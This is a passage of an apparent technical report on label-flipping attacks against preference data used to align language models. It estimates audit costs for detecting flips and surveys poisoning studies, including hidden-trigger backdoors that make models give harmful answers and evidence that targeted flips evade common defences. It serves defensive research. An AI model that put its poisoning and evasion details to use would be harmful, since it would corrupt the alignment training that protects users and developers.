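Even 79,700 runs may be too few. If 300 flips together move a score from 0 to 1, each contributes about 1/300 on average, compared with about 1/50 for each of 50 poisoned photographs. The random error in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so measuring an effect a sixth as large takes 36 times as many runs, or about 450,000.

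The method's theory does not remove this problem. Lin and colleagues prove that the total error of the estimated coefficients is at most a constant times √(k log N/M), which is why they describe the number of runs needed as proportional to k log N. But if each of 300 flips has an AME of 1/300, a defender who guesses that every AME is zero has a total error of only √300/300 = 0.06. As with the guarantee for R³M, a small total error doesn't mean that the method located any flips. For the bound to fall below the error of that guess, the number of runs must grow with k² log N.

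Grouping the data can greatly reduce the number of runs a search needs. In one test, Lin and colleagues poisoned 15 of 307,159 reviewers, all in two of 308 groups. Their method first looked for suspicious groups and then for reviewers inside them. With 1,588 runs, it found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false alarms, while a direct search with the same number of runs found none. Annotators would be natural groups in preference data. If all the flipped labels came from ten of 1,000 annotators, finding those ten would take about 1,600 runs at c = 16.

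Influence functions require no retraining, but in the test with 20 poisoned photographs, only two of them were among the 190 with the highest influence.

AME also requires the defender to know which behaviour to investigate. In the image tests, Lin and colleagues already had a manipulated image that the model got wrong, which a developer who merely suspects tampering would not have. With such an example, the search can be very specific. When Lin and colleagues planted three attacks in the same dataset, each query found its own attack's images with a precision of at least 96%. The developer can also reuse the trained models to investigate other behaviours without further training.

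A defender who knows that the resulting behaviour is bad can look for the labels that promote it, which works even when most labels on a topic are flipped. On a topic with 500 pairs, 300 of them flipped, a defender who trusts the majority flags only correct labels. The labels that promote the bad behaviour are the 300 flips and about 26 honest errors, so a search that found them all would have a precision of 92%. On larger topics, where correct labels are the majority, such a search would give the same list as flagging every label that disagrees with the majority.

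### Having someone read the pool

People and language models can judge labels without an earlier copy or a known bad behaviour. But to check a pool of 231 pairs for a wrong label, they have to read all 231 unless they find one early. Testing a pool therefore takes about 231 times as much work as testing one pair, again far above the limit of 28. Each pair is in about eight pools, so testing all 3,560 pools would take about 822,000 readings, compared with 100,000 for reading every pair once.

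A reader could record each verdict and reuse it when the same pair appears in another pool. This avoids judging a pair twice, but the reader still examines all 100,000 pairs, so pooling saves no work. Testing in several rounds doesn't help either, because the first round alone covers the whole dataset.

A language model may be able to take all 231 pairs in one request, but providers generally charge by the amount of text, so the request costs roughly as much as 231 separate ones. The model would also have to recognise a single flip among about 30 honest errors. Even an exact count of the wrong labels would not reveal the flip, because the number of honest errors typically varies by about five from pool to pool.

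Reading only part of each pool would meet the cost condition, but the test would miss most flips. A reader who checks 27 of the 231 pairs, just under the limit, has a 12% chance of finding a single flip.

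## What an audit by relabelling costs

A defender who has no earlier copy of the labels and no known bad behaviour to trace has to relabel pairs one at a time. In relabelling, a person or a model judges a pair again without seeing the stored label. The total cost is the price of one judgement times the number of judgements, and that number depends heavily on what the defender wants to show.

### The price of one judgement

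Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference label costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples, so the estimate covers only the annotators' pay. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a wider range, from about $1 to more than $10. Liu and colleagues paid less, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that pace, relabelling the running example would take 8 to 12 months.

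Hourly pay gives a similar price. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds on average to say which of two long answers to a difficult question was better. The recruitment platform Prolific, in *Get expert human feedback, fast*, recommends paying at least $12 an hour and usually charges companies a further 42.8%. At $12 an hour plus that fee, seven minutes of work costs $2.00. Short texts cost far less to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per human label for TikTok comments.

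Expert time can cost much more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, or $58 for the same seven minutes. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume a high-quality expert annotation costs about $100, but their annotations are training problems with answers, which take longer to produce than a preference.

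A model's judgement costs about a cent or less. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B, an open model, judge 105,882 pairs 32 times each and took the majority verdict. This cost $1,053, or about one cent per pair. But a premium model can cost nearly as much as crowdworkers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming 10,000 tokens each, against £0.41 for three crowdworkers to label the same example.

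The calculations below use $1.30 for each human relabel and one cent for each model judgment. Both prices are low for a developer who has to buy annotation through a vendor. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as small, and says buyers often throw out much of the early batches.

### How large a sample must be to contain a flip

Auditors who look for rare fraud often use discovery sampling, which asks how many records they must check to be reasonably sure of meeting at least one bad one. If a fraction f of the labels are flips, a random label is not a flip with probability 1 − f, and s random labels include no flip with probability (1 − f)^s. Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the desired confidence, gives

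s = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − f).

If f = 0.3% of the labels are tampered, a random sample needs 2.996/0.003005, or 998, labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered label. Drawing without repeats from a file of 100,000 lowers the number only to about 994. Relabelling the sample costs $1,300, and a dataset ten times as large would need a sample of almost the same size.

The formula assumes that the auditor can recognise a flipped label on sight. This can hold if the developer kept the annotators' original votes or written reasons in a separate archive. A stored label that contradicts the original vote results from tampering or a clerical error, not from an annotator's misjudgement. The developer can compare every label if the archive is a digital file. If it is on paper, or a supplier will release only part of it, 1,000 records is a reasonable number to request.

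A reviewer who has only the prompt and the two responses can't conclude from a wrong label that someone tampered with it. Among 998 labels from the running example, about 132 will be wrong, and about three of those will be flips.

### Detecting a small excess of wrong labels

The reviewer can still count. If the honest error rate e is known, tampering should push the share of wrong labels above it. A flip at random makes a correct label wrong with probability 1 − e and a wrong one correct with probability e, so the share rises from e to

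w = e + (1 − 2e)f.

In the running example, w is 13.22% instead of 13%. To tell the two apart with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, the reviewer needs

s = [1.645·√(e(1 − e)) + 0.842·√(w(1 − w))]²/(w − e)²

relabels, which is about 143,000. The dataset holds only 100,000. If the attacker reversed only correct labels, the share rises to 13.3% and about 78,000 relabels are enough. That is still more than three-quarters of the dataset, at a cost of about $101,000.

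| Corruption fraction | Labels to check if every wrong label is a flip | Relabels with 13% honest errors and random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,280,000 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 143,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 13,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 145 |

The two columns grow at different rates. Without honest errors, halving the corruption fraction doubles the sample. With them it roughly quadruples the sample, because the excess has to stand out from chance variation. (The second column is also the more lenient test. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 95% would add another 75%.)

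The reviewer's best option against random flips is to relabel all 100,000 pairs. The flips add 222 wrong labels on average, while the number of honest errors varies by chance with a standard deviation of 106. The audit would cost $130,000 and flag the dataset as tampered with 67% of the time.

Even this assumes that the defender knows the honest rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. Nobody knows it that precisely; the two random samples that Min and colleagues reviewed gave 13% and 33%. A defender could measure the rate on a clean batch gathered in the same way, but both batches would then vary by chance, and each would need about 286,000 relabels. A slightly more tired group of annotators would also produce the same excess as the attacker.

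### Correcting labels is not the same as proving tampering

Suppose the developer pays for the full audit anyway, with reviewers who make no mistakes. They find 13,222 wrong labels, of which about 261 (2.0%) are flips. The other 39 flips corrected honest errors, so the reviewers mark those labels as right.

Relabelling works as a way of cleaning the dataset. The developer reverses all 13,222 labels on the list, at a cost of $9.83 each, which removes every harmful flip along with the honest errors. This doesn't require telling the two apart, but the list is nearly worthless as evidence of tampering because it mixes them.

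Reviewers' own mistakes make the list worse. If a reviewer also errs 13% of the time, independently of the first annotator, the two will disagree on 22.6% of the untampered labels. The list then has about 22,800 entries, of which 232 are flips.

For a developer who only wants good labels, relabelling everything by hand is also poor value, because commissioning the data afresh costs the same $1.30 per pair. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a language model labels the pairs, people judge a selected 6% or 7%, and a reward model trained on the combination relabels the whole dataset. Models trained on the result had a higher win rate than models trained on the full set of human labels. In the running example, 100,000 language-model labels and 6,000 human ones would cost about $8,800.

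Relabelling replaces the stored labels, so it removes the flipped ones without anyone having to find them. However, the human judgements have to be new. In the RLTHF experiments they came from the original dataset. If a defender took them from a tampered dataset, any flips among the pairs selected for human judgement would survive.

### Asking more people about the same pair

More votes make a verdict more reliable. If reviewers err independently 13% of the time, a majority of three is wrong on 4.6% of pairs and a majority of five on 1.8%. Five votes on every pair in the running example would cost $650,000 and bring the defender's results close to those of the perfect reviewer, for whom flips make up 2.0% of the list.

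Some pairs have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences on open-ended questions, with many people judging each example, and found that the level of disagreement varied substantially between examples. If readers divide evenly on a pair, even a hundred votes won't help an auditor tell whether the stored label was tampered with.

Votes could in principle expose a flip on a very clear pair. As calculated for R³M, when 0.3% of labels are flipped at random, a label is more likely flipped than honest only if fewer than 0.3% of honest judges would have chosen it. By the discovery formula, with readers in place of labels, establishing that would require 998 people to judge the pair and all of them to reject the stored label. This would cost about $1,300 for a single pair.

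The audit needs fewer votes if the attacker flipped labels on clear pairs. If all 300 flips are among 20,000 clear pairs, 1.5% of those pairs are corrupted, and about 200 unanimous votes are enough. That still costs $260 per pair, before counting the pairs that turn out to be honest errors.

Repeated votes from one model are cheap but can't replace a crowd. Qwen's 32 votes matched their own majority 91.9% of the time on helpfulness pairs, which measures how consistently the model votes. Banerjee and colleagues point out that such consistency does not mean the model reflects human preferences.

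### Screening before human review

The next table shows the cost of human review for the running example when a suspicion score or a model judge is used to choose which labels people review. It uses the detection rates from the earlier tests and assumes that the human reviewer makes no mistakes. The influence rows exclude the cost of training the reward model and computing the scores.

| What decides which labels people review | Labels reviewed | Flips among them | Cost | Cost per flip |
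|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all labels) | 100,000 | 300 | $130,000 | $433 |
| Influence score, 80% recall, sycophancy test | 51,200 | 240 | $66,500 | $277 |
| Model judge that agrees with 70% of labels | 30,100 | 210 | $40,200 | $191 |
| Influence score, 80% recall, length test | 33,700 | 240 | $43,900 | $183 |
| Influence score, top 1%, length test | 1,035 | 38 | $1,350 | $35 |

The first flips are cheap to find. Extending the review from the top 1% to 80% recall finds another 202 flips for about $42,500, or $210 each. A defender who wants only a few examples to investigate should therefore stop early, while one who wants most of the flips can stop at 80% recall and save about two-thirds of the cost of a full review.

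The last column, "Cost per flip", makes the review look more useful than it is, because the reviewer still can't tell which of the wrong labels are flips. In Min and colleagues' survey of unaltered data, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong. If that rate held for the honest labels in the top 1%, the reviewer would find about 507 wrong labels, 38 of them flips. The human review would double precision, from 3.7% to 7.5%, mostly by removing correct labels from the suspect set.

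Based on the same survey, screening looks much better for correcting errors. At a 13% error rate, reviewing random labels costs $10 per wrong label found, compared with $2.77 when reviewing only the hundred most suspect labels.

### When one annotator made all the flips

The audits so far treat the 300 flips as scattered. Now suppose that 100 annotators contributed 1,000 labels each and one of them made all 300 flips. The flips are still 0.3% of the whole file, but they are 30% of that person's labels. If they fell at random within that person's work, 35.2% of that person's labels are wrong, compared with 13% of everyone else's.

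The defender can easily detect a gap of 22 points by relabelling 100 labels from each annotator and flagging anyone with 26 or more wrong. An honest annotator averages 13 wrong and has about a 0.036% chance of reaching 26, so the chance of flagging any of the 99 honest annotators is 3.5%. The dishonest annotator averages 35 wrong and is caught about 98% of the time. The audit requires 10,000 relabels, which cost $13,000.

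Working in two rounds is cheaper:

1. Relabel 30 labels from each annotator, 3,000 in all. Keep those with six or more wrong. The dishonest annotator passes this cut 98% of the time, and so do about 19 honest ones.
2. Relabel 70 more from each of these 20 or so people, then apply the same limit of 26 in 100.

The audit would take about 4,400 relabels in total, or $5,700, and would still have at least a 95% chance of catching the right person. If reviewers erred 13% of the time, the gap would narrow to 16 points and the defender would need about 2.4 times as many relabels.

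Once the defender knows whose labels to check, relabelling that person's 1,000 labels costs $1,300 and finds 352 wrong ones, of which 261 are flips. Precision is 74%, compared with 2.0% for the full audit. A developer who doesn't need to know which labels were flipped can instead drop all 1,000, which make up 1% of the data.

The test only identifies an annotator who is often wrong, and careless annotators are common. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", the researchers paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples but used only the answers of those they judged reliable. This raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, so more than half the money went on discarded answers. An honest annotator who was assigned the hardest topics could also reach 35%. To show intent, the defender has to check whether the wrong labels favour one outcome.

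The test also depends on the flips being concentrated. If ten annotators flipped 30 labels each, 15.2% of their labels would be wrong, and separating them from the rest would take more than 5,800 relabels per person, but each has only 1,000 labels. Under the same assumptions, someone who flips fewer than about 75 of 1,000 labels can't be singled out reliably even if the defender relabels all 1,000. In datasets like HelpSteer3-Preference, where thousands of people contributed a few dozen judgements each, the same problem arises even if no annotators collude.

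Knowing only which supplier each label came from helps much less. Suppose five suppliers delivered 20,000 labels each and one of them is the source of all 300 flips. That supplier's share of wrong labels would be 14.1% instead of 13%. Detecting the difference takes about 58,000 relabels and costs $76,000, and the result would mean little because two honest suppliers could easily differ by one percentage point. A buyer who can negotiate for one extra column in the delivered file should ask for annotator identifiers.

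### A few trusted judgements against a dishonest majority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a harder version, in which most raters may be dishonest, and the dishonest ones may collude and know how the honest ones behave. The project manager can rate a few items personally. The aim is to select a fraction β of the items, with average quality at most ε below that of the true best fraction β.

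The method relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing with one another. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, they form a cluster of that size, and at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. The manager then uses their own ratings to identify which cluster to trust. Without the manager's ratings, the problem has no solution when α is below one half, because the dishonest raters could copy the honest pattern exactly with the items shuffled.

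Two raters usually have no items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by searching for a table with a simple structure, in which many rows are alike. It also makes every rater endorse the same number of items, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by endorsing half the list.

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the manager has to rate 1/(βε²) items. If there are as many raters as items, each rater has to rate 1/(βα³ε⁴) items. Neither number grows with the size of the dataset, even though the result assumes little about the dishonest raters.

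The accuracy needed here requires a very large number of ratings. If each pair counts as a "good" item when its first response is better, β is about one half, and the manager's formula gives 200 ratings for ε = 0.1. Noticing errors in 0.3% of the selection requires an ε of about 0.003, for which the formula gives 222,000. The raters' requirement is even harder to meet. At ε = 0.1 it is already about 20,000 ratings per pair, while the running example has one. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the raters' requirement could be much lower, but they show that the manager's is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β. The theorem guarantees the quality of the selected items but doesn't identify the dishonest raters.

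Their central idea does apply to preference labels, in a simpler form. If an attacker flips 300 of a topic's 500 pairs, every method that assumes the majority is correct will favor the flipped labels. A trusted reviewer who relabels ten pairs from that topic will find five or more wrong labels 91% of the time, compared with about once in 190 tries on an untampered topic.

A defender who doesn't know which topic was flooded can sample every topic. If the running example divides into 200 topics of 500 pairs, relabelling ten pairs from each costs $2,600 and produces about one false alarm, which another ten relabels should settle. Relabelling the flooded topic in full costs $650. If the attacker reversed only correct labels, this turns up all 300 flips and 26 honest errors, which meets the standard for near location.

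An audit can nearly locate the flips for about $3,300, provided the attacker put them all in one topic and the defender's list of topics happens to separate that topic from the rest. If the same 300 flips were spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic would have 15 flips among its 500 labels, and relabelling ten labels per topic would show nothing unusual.

### Costs for three dataset sizes

The last table keeps the corruption fraction at 0.3%, so the three datasets contain 30, 300 and 3,000 flips. Looking up an original vote counts as one relabel at $1.30. The annotator row covers the case where one of 100 annotators flipped 30% of their labels, and the topic row covers the case where one of 200 topics has 60% of its labels flipped. The cost of each search doesn't depend on dataset size, because the number of groups is fixed. Only the cost of relabelling the topic at the end grows. If oncologists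 did the relabelling at $58 a judgement, the human part of every figure would be about 45 times as high.

| Audit | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels | Result for 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sample against the original votes | $1,200 | $1,300 | $1,300 | 95% chance of meeting a flip |
| Count wrong labels, random flips, honest error rate known exactly | too few labels | too few labels | $186,000 | at best a 67% chance of detection |
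| Have a model judge every pair | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 210 flips among 30,100 suspects |
| Have people review the model's suspects | $4,000 | $40,200 | $402,000 | the same 210 flips, still mixed with honest errors |
| Have people review the top 1% by influence | $135 | $1,350 | $13,500 | 38 flips among about 507 wrong labels |
| Have people relabel every pair | $13,000 | $130,000 | $1,300,000 | 261 flips among 13,222 wrong labels |
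| Single out one dishonest annotator | $5,700 | $5,700 | $5,700 | the right name at least 95% of the time |
| Find one flooded topic and relabel it | $2,700 | $3,300 | $9,100 | 300 flips among 326 wrong labels, 91% of the time |

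## Whether flips too few to locate still change the model

An audit can miss 300 flips spread over many topics. To find half of them, a defender would need a suspicion score with an AUC of 0.992, and no score tested on preference labels comes near that. This matters only if so few flips can change the model. Researchers have measured the effect of flips for three attacker goals: changing the model's behaviour on every prompt, changing it on one topic, and planting a hidden trigger, a string that causes harmful behaviour whenever it appears in a prompt.

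### How many altered labels changed a model

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, reversed 5% of the labels in two datasets to make models write longer answers. They did not change any prompts or responses. After DPO on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic HH, Llama-2 7B's answers were on average 108% longer than when it was trained on the original labels. With 30% fewer flips, the answers were still 87% longer.

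Making a model harmful on every prompt took far more flips. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that reversing 25% of the labels, selected for their influence, did about as much harm to Mistral 7B as reversing 50% at random.

Narrower goals need fewer flips, at least in reward models. Wu and colleagues' attack on safety training succeeded with 0.3% of the labels flipped, and Shi and colleagues' attack lowered a safety score with 0.5% flipped.

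To plant a hidden trigger, an attacker edits the prompt as well as the label. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used about 42,500 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic HH. They added a trigger to the end of some prompts and reversed the labels on those pairs. A reward model trained with 212 altered records scored the harmless response higher in 42.5% of test pairs that contained the trigger, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a normal test would not reveal the tampering.

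The language model was harder to change. After reinforcement learning, it gave harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger only when at least 5% of the records, about 2,130, were altered. For a trigger limited to prompts about murder, 3% was enough.

DPO, which has no separate reward model, needed fewer records for the trigger to work. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on the same data and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. The rating was 3.42 with 212 selected records and 2.26 with 212 random ones, no higher than with 43.

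Some attackers add new pairs instead of altering old ones. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted pairs that favoured praise or criticism of a named company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They measured how often a reward model preferred such a message to the response people had originally chosen. An inserted pair can contain any text the attacker likes, so these results do not show what the same number of flips would do.

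| Study | What the researchers altered | Records | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusaka and colleagues, Anthropic HH | labels only | 8,040 | 5% | answers 108% longer |
| the same, with fewer flips | labels only | 5,640 | 3.5% | answers 87% longer |
| Kusaka and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | labels only | 3,700 | 5% | answers 29% longer |
| the same, with fewer flips | labels only | 3,300 | 4.5% | answers 29% longer |
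| Shi and colleagues | labels only | 510 | 0.5% | reward model's safety score 92.3 → 83.1 |
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B reward model | labels and trigger | 212 | 0.5% | accuracy with trigger 73.3% → 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 13B reward model | labels and trigger | 212 | 0.5% | accuracy with trigger 76.3% → 45.1% |
| Rando and Tramèr, language models | labels and trigger | 2,130 | 5% | harmful answers to the trigger |
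| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | labels and trigger | 212 | 0.5% | harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic HH | inserted pairs | 2,000 | 4.6% | preference for the message 22% → 88% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | inserted pairs | 3,500 | 1% | preference for the message 65% → 90% |

In these experiments, the smallest share of pure flips that changed a tuned language model was about 3.5%, nearly twelve times the share in the running example. The results at 0.3% and 0.5% without a trigger are for reward models, and Rando and Tramèr found that a reward model can be badly wrong while the language model trained on it still behaves well.

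### The part of a flip that reaches the model

Kusaka and colleagues could use fewer flips because different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. If the features are fixed, the fitted scores depend on the labels only through their projection onto the features. In the linear model used earlier, the part of the flips that changes the scores is therefore (I − P)e, while a defender who looks for inconsistencies sees only the remainder, Pe.

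When flips are unrelated to the features, on average only a fraction p/n of the squared length of the vector of label changes affects the scores, where p is the number of features and n is the number of labels. With 4,096 features and 100,000 labels, that is about 4%, which helps explain why random flips do so little harm. An attacker who picks flips that all push the scores the same way does more damage per flip and leaves less evidence.

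Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to a fixed representation never reduces the amount of tampering a given attack requires. Their proof assumes that the attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount, which is only roughly true when each pair has one label. However, extra features also leave the defender with less evidence of the flips.

### How far one flip moves the gradient

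For DPO, one can say exactly what a single flip does, provided the model is log-linear. This means that the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to exp(θᵀψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed list of features and θ the weights in training. Let vᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, and mᵢ the margin. The label's contribution to the gradient of the loss is

−β σ(−mᵢ) vᵢ before the flip, and +β σ(mᵢ) vᵢ after it.

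Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by βvᵢ, whatever the weights are. The same identity makes the pulls of 0.12 and 0.88 in the first section's example add up to 1.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* derives this constant shift and uses it to find a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. If every response's features have length at most 1, then vᵢ has length at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. To make training settle at a chosen target, the shifts must cancel the untampered dataset's gradient g at that target. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips.

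In a neural network the features change during training, so the shift changes too. The result is exact only when the features are frozen.

### Whether the fraction or the number matters

The gradient g in that bound is a sum over all labels. If a developer doubles the dataset with more labels of the same kind, g roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips. For a fixed target, the bound therefore sets a minimum fraction of labels to flip. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies inserted pairs and finds that the number an attacker needs also depends on the size of the existing dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* summarises that dependence as linear.

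An experiment on pretraining, which comes before any preference training, points the other way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports successful attacks on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using nearly the same number of planted examples each time, even though the largest models had trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

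The two results are compatible if the effect of the flips depends on how many honest labels bear on the same behaviour. Suppose a single score difference decides each kind of comparison, 13% of the unflipped labels are honest errors, and the attacker reverses 300 correct labels. The table shows the probability that the fitted model assigns to the correct preference.

| Labels that bear on the behaviour | Without the flips | With 300 flips |
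|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the whole dataset) | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| 5,000 | 87.8% | 81.8% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 60.9% |
| 500 | 94.8% | 34.8% |

When a dataset doubles, an ordinary topic grows from 500 pairs to 1,000, and 300 flips no longer reverse the model's preference there. The attacker has to flip more labels to keep the same fraction. But honest prompts don't contain a hidden trigger, so more honest data adds no labels that contradict the altered ones, and a fixed number of flips could be enough at any dataset size.

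None of the preference experiments kept the number of altered labels fixed while the dataset grew, so they don't settle this question. Rando and Tramèr come closest. At 3%, their trigger failed after one pass of reinforcement learning and worked after two, though less well than at 5% after one pass. Two passes at 3% include more altered prompts than one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr conclude that the rate probably matters more than the number. But repeating the same 1,280 altered prompts is not equivalent to adding new ones, and the second pass repeated the honest prompts as well.

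Baumgärtner and colleagues' two datasets are weak evidence that the number of inserted pairs matters more than their share. The inserted pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other, yet the two reward models ended up preferring the planted message about equally often. However, the model with the smaller share had favoured that message far more to begin with.

In the running example, this means 300 flips spread evenly over the whole dataset should do almost nothing, while 300 flips on one topic of 500 pairs reverse what the model learns there. An audit that samples every topic would probably find the second attack but miss a smaller one. Suppose a topic of 500 pairs includes 50 about a single company, and the attacker flips 30 of those. The flips outnumber the honest labels on that company but make up only 0.03% of the dataset. A reviewer who relabels ten pairs from the topic has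 only about a 2% chance of finding the five wrong labels needed to raise an alarm.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

A developer can try to limit the damage without looking for the flips. One precaution is to train the reward model and the language model on separate data, which made Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack less effective. Another is to cap each label's influence during training, as R³M does.

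Trim-K, the method by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier, is based on the constant gradient shift. It removes the K pairs whose responses differ most in their features. Yang and colleagues define the impact of pair i as sᵢ = β‖vᵢ‖, the size of the shift that flipping its label would cause. A flip doesn't change the length of vᵢ, so the defender can compute every impact from the tampered file before training.

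Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives less weight to the K pairs with the largest impact. The pair ranked r gets the weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so the top-ranked pair counts least. The method behaves like Trim-K when τ is small and like ordinary DPO when τ is large.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient under Trim-K can be from the gradient of ordinary DPO on the untampered data. Let S be the sum of the K largest impacts and d the next largest. For any set of at most K flips, the distance is at most

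(S + Kd)/n + Kd/(n − K).

The first term covers what the model loses when the defender discards pairs, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. Dividing the bound by a measure of the loss's curvature gives a limit on how much the weights change. This limit can be very loose, because the loss is nearly flat along features that few labels involve.

### What the bound promises

A defender who does nothing also has a guarantee. Without trimming, K flips shift the average gradient by the sum of their vectors βvᵢ divided by n. The length of that sum is at most S, so the error is at most

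S/n.

Trim-K's bound is this same S/n plus two terms that are never negative, so it is never smaller than the worst case for undefended DPO. The bound equals that worst case only if every impact after the top K is zero. If all pairs have the same impact, Trim-K's bound in the running example is 0.9% of that impact, about three times the 0.3% for undefended DPO.

The bound for Soft-Trim-K has the same weakness. Its formula also contains at least all of S and divides by the total weight of the pairs, which is at most n.

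Trimming can still help. The term (S + Kd)/n covers the worst case, in which removing the top K pairs changes the gradient as much as possible. If the remaining pairs teach the model nearly the same thing, the actual loss from removing the top K is close to zero, and trimming helps whenever the attacker flipped the removed pairs. But the defender would need the untampered labels to measure that loss. Any advantage has to come from the particular dataset and attack, and Yang and colleagues say their theorem does not rank defences.

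### Losses designed for random noise

Other methods keep all the pairs and change the loss. The best known of those that Yang and colleagues tested is rDPO, which assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability ε, independently of the others. With ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), it replaces the usual loss by

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips at rate ε, this equals the loss on the correct label. The slope shows how it works. An ordinary label pulls with strength σ(−m), and under rDPO it pulls with strength

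σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

rDPO adds the same extra pull toward every recorded label. Random flips weaken the average gradient by a predictable amount, and the extra pull restores it. But flipped labels also get the extra pull, so if the flips all push in one direction, rDPO pushes harder in that direction. With ε = 0.3, the extra pull is 0.75. With ε = 0.003 (0.3%, the share in the running example), it is only 0.003, and rDPO is practically the same as DPO.

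Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that match the model's current preferences. At the setting used in the tests, each label's weight is proportional to σ(m), as in Fujisawa and colleagues' loss with γ = 1. This reduces the influence of isolated mistakes. But once a model has learned the attacker's preference, the honest labels conflict with it and get less weight.

WDPO and KLDPO are meant for a different problem, in which the people or prompts in deployment differ from those in the training data. WDPO penalises sensitivity to small changes in the responses' features, and KLDPO gives more weight to labels the model fits badly.

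### Results with 30% of the labels flipped

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 160,000 pairs from a Reddit dataset, with 48,000 labels flipped. They trained a log-linear model on 384 features from a small frozen text encoder. For 35,256 of the pairs, the two responses had identical features, so flipping the label could not affect the model. The features were probably identical because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and response combined.

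The table gives the KL divergence, which measures how much each model's choices among 100 candidate responses differ from those of a model trained by DPO on the clean labels. "Penalty" marks versions penalized for moving away from the starting model. The targeted flips were meant to steer the model to a particular set of weights.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
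|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
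| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K was by far the best method when the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs it removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 48,000 pairs, since Trim-K with the same K produced the same figure on clean data. Against the targeted flips, it did worse than no defence. It removed 20,232 of them along with 27,768 unflipped labels, which lowered the corruption fraction only from 30% to 25%.

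rDPO had the opposite profile. Given the true flip rate, it removed three-quarters of the damage from random flips, but it nearly quadrupled the damage from targeted ones. A developer who chooses rDPO is therefore betting that nobody is attacking. WDPO and KLDPO held up best against the targeted attack, but on clean data they changed the model more than 48,000 random flips changed ordinary DPO.

The penalty accounts for most of the reduction in divergence under targeted flips, lowering that of DPO from 0.289 to 0.130 by itself. Trimming lowers it further to 0.118. The choice of pairs to trim matters, since removing the same number at random gave a divergence about 0.009 higher than Trim-K with the penalty.

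### Results with fewer flips

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that flipping 30% of the labels is a severe test. They also ran the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets, with corruption fractions down to 5%. At 5%, the attacker can flip 300 labels, as many as in the running example, but in a much smaller dataset. The KL divergence in the table for these runs covers only the two responses in each pair, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

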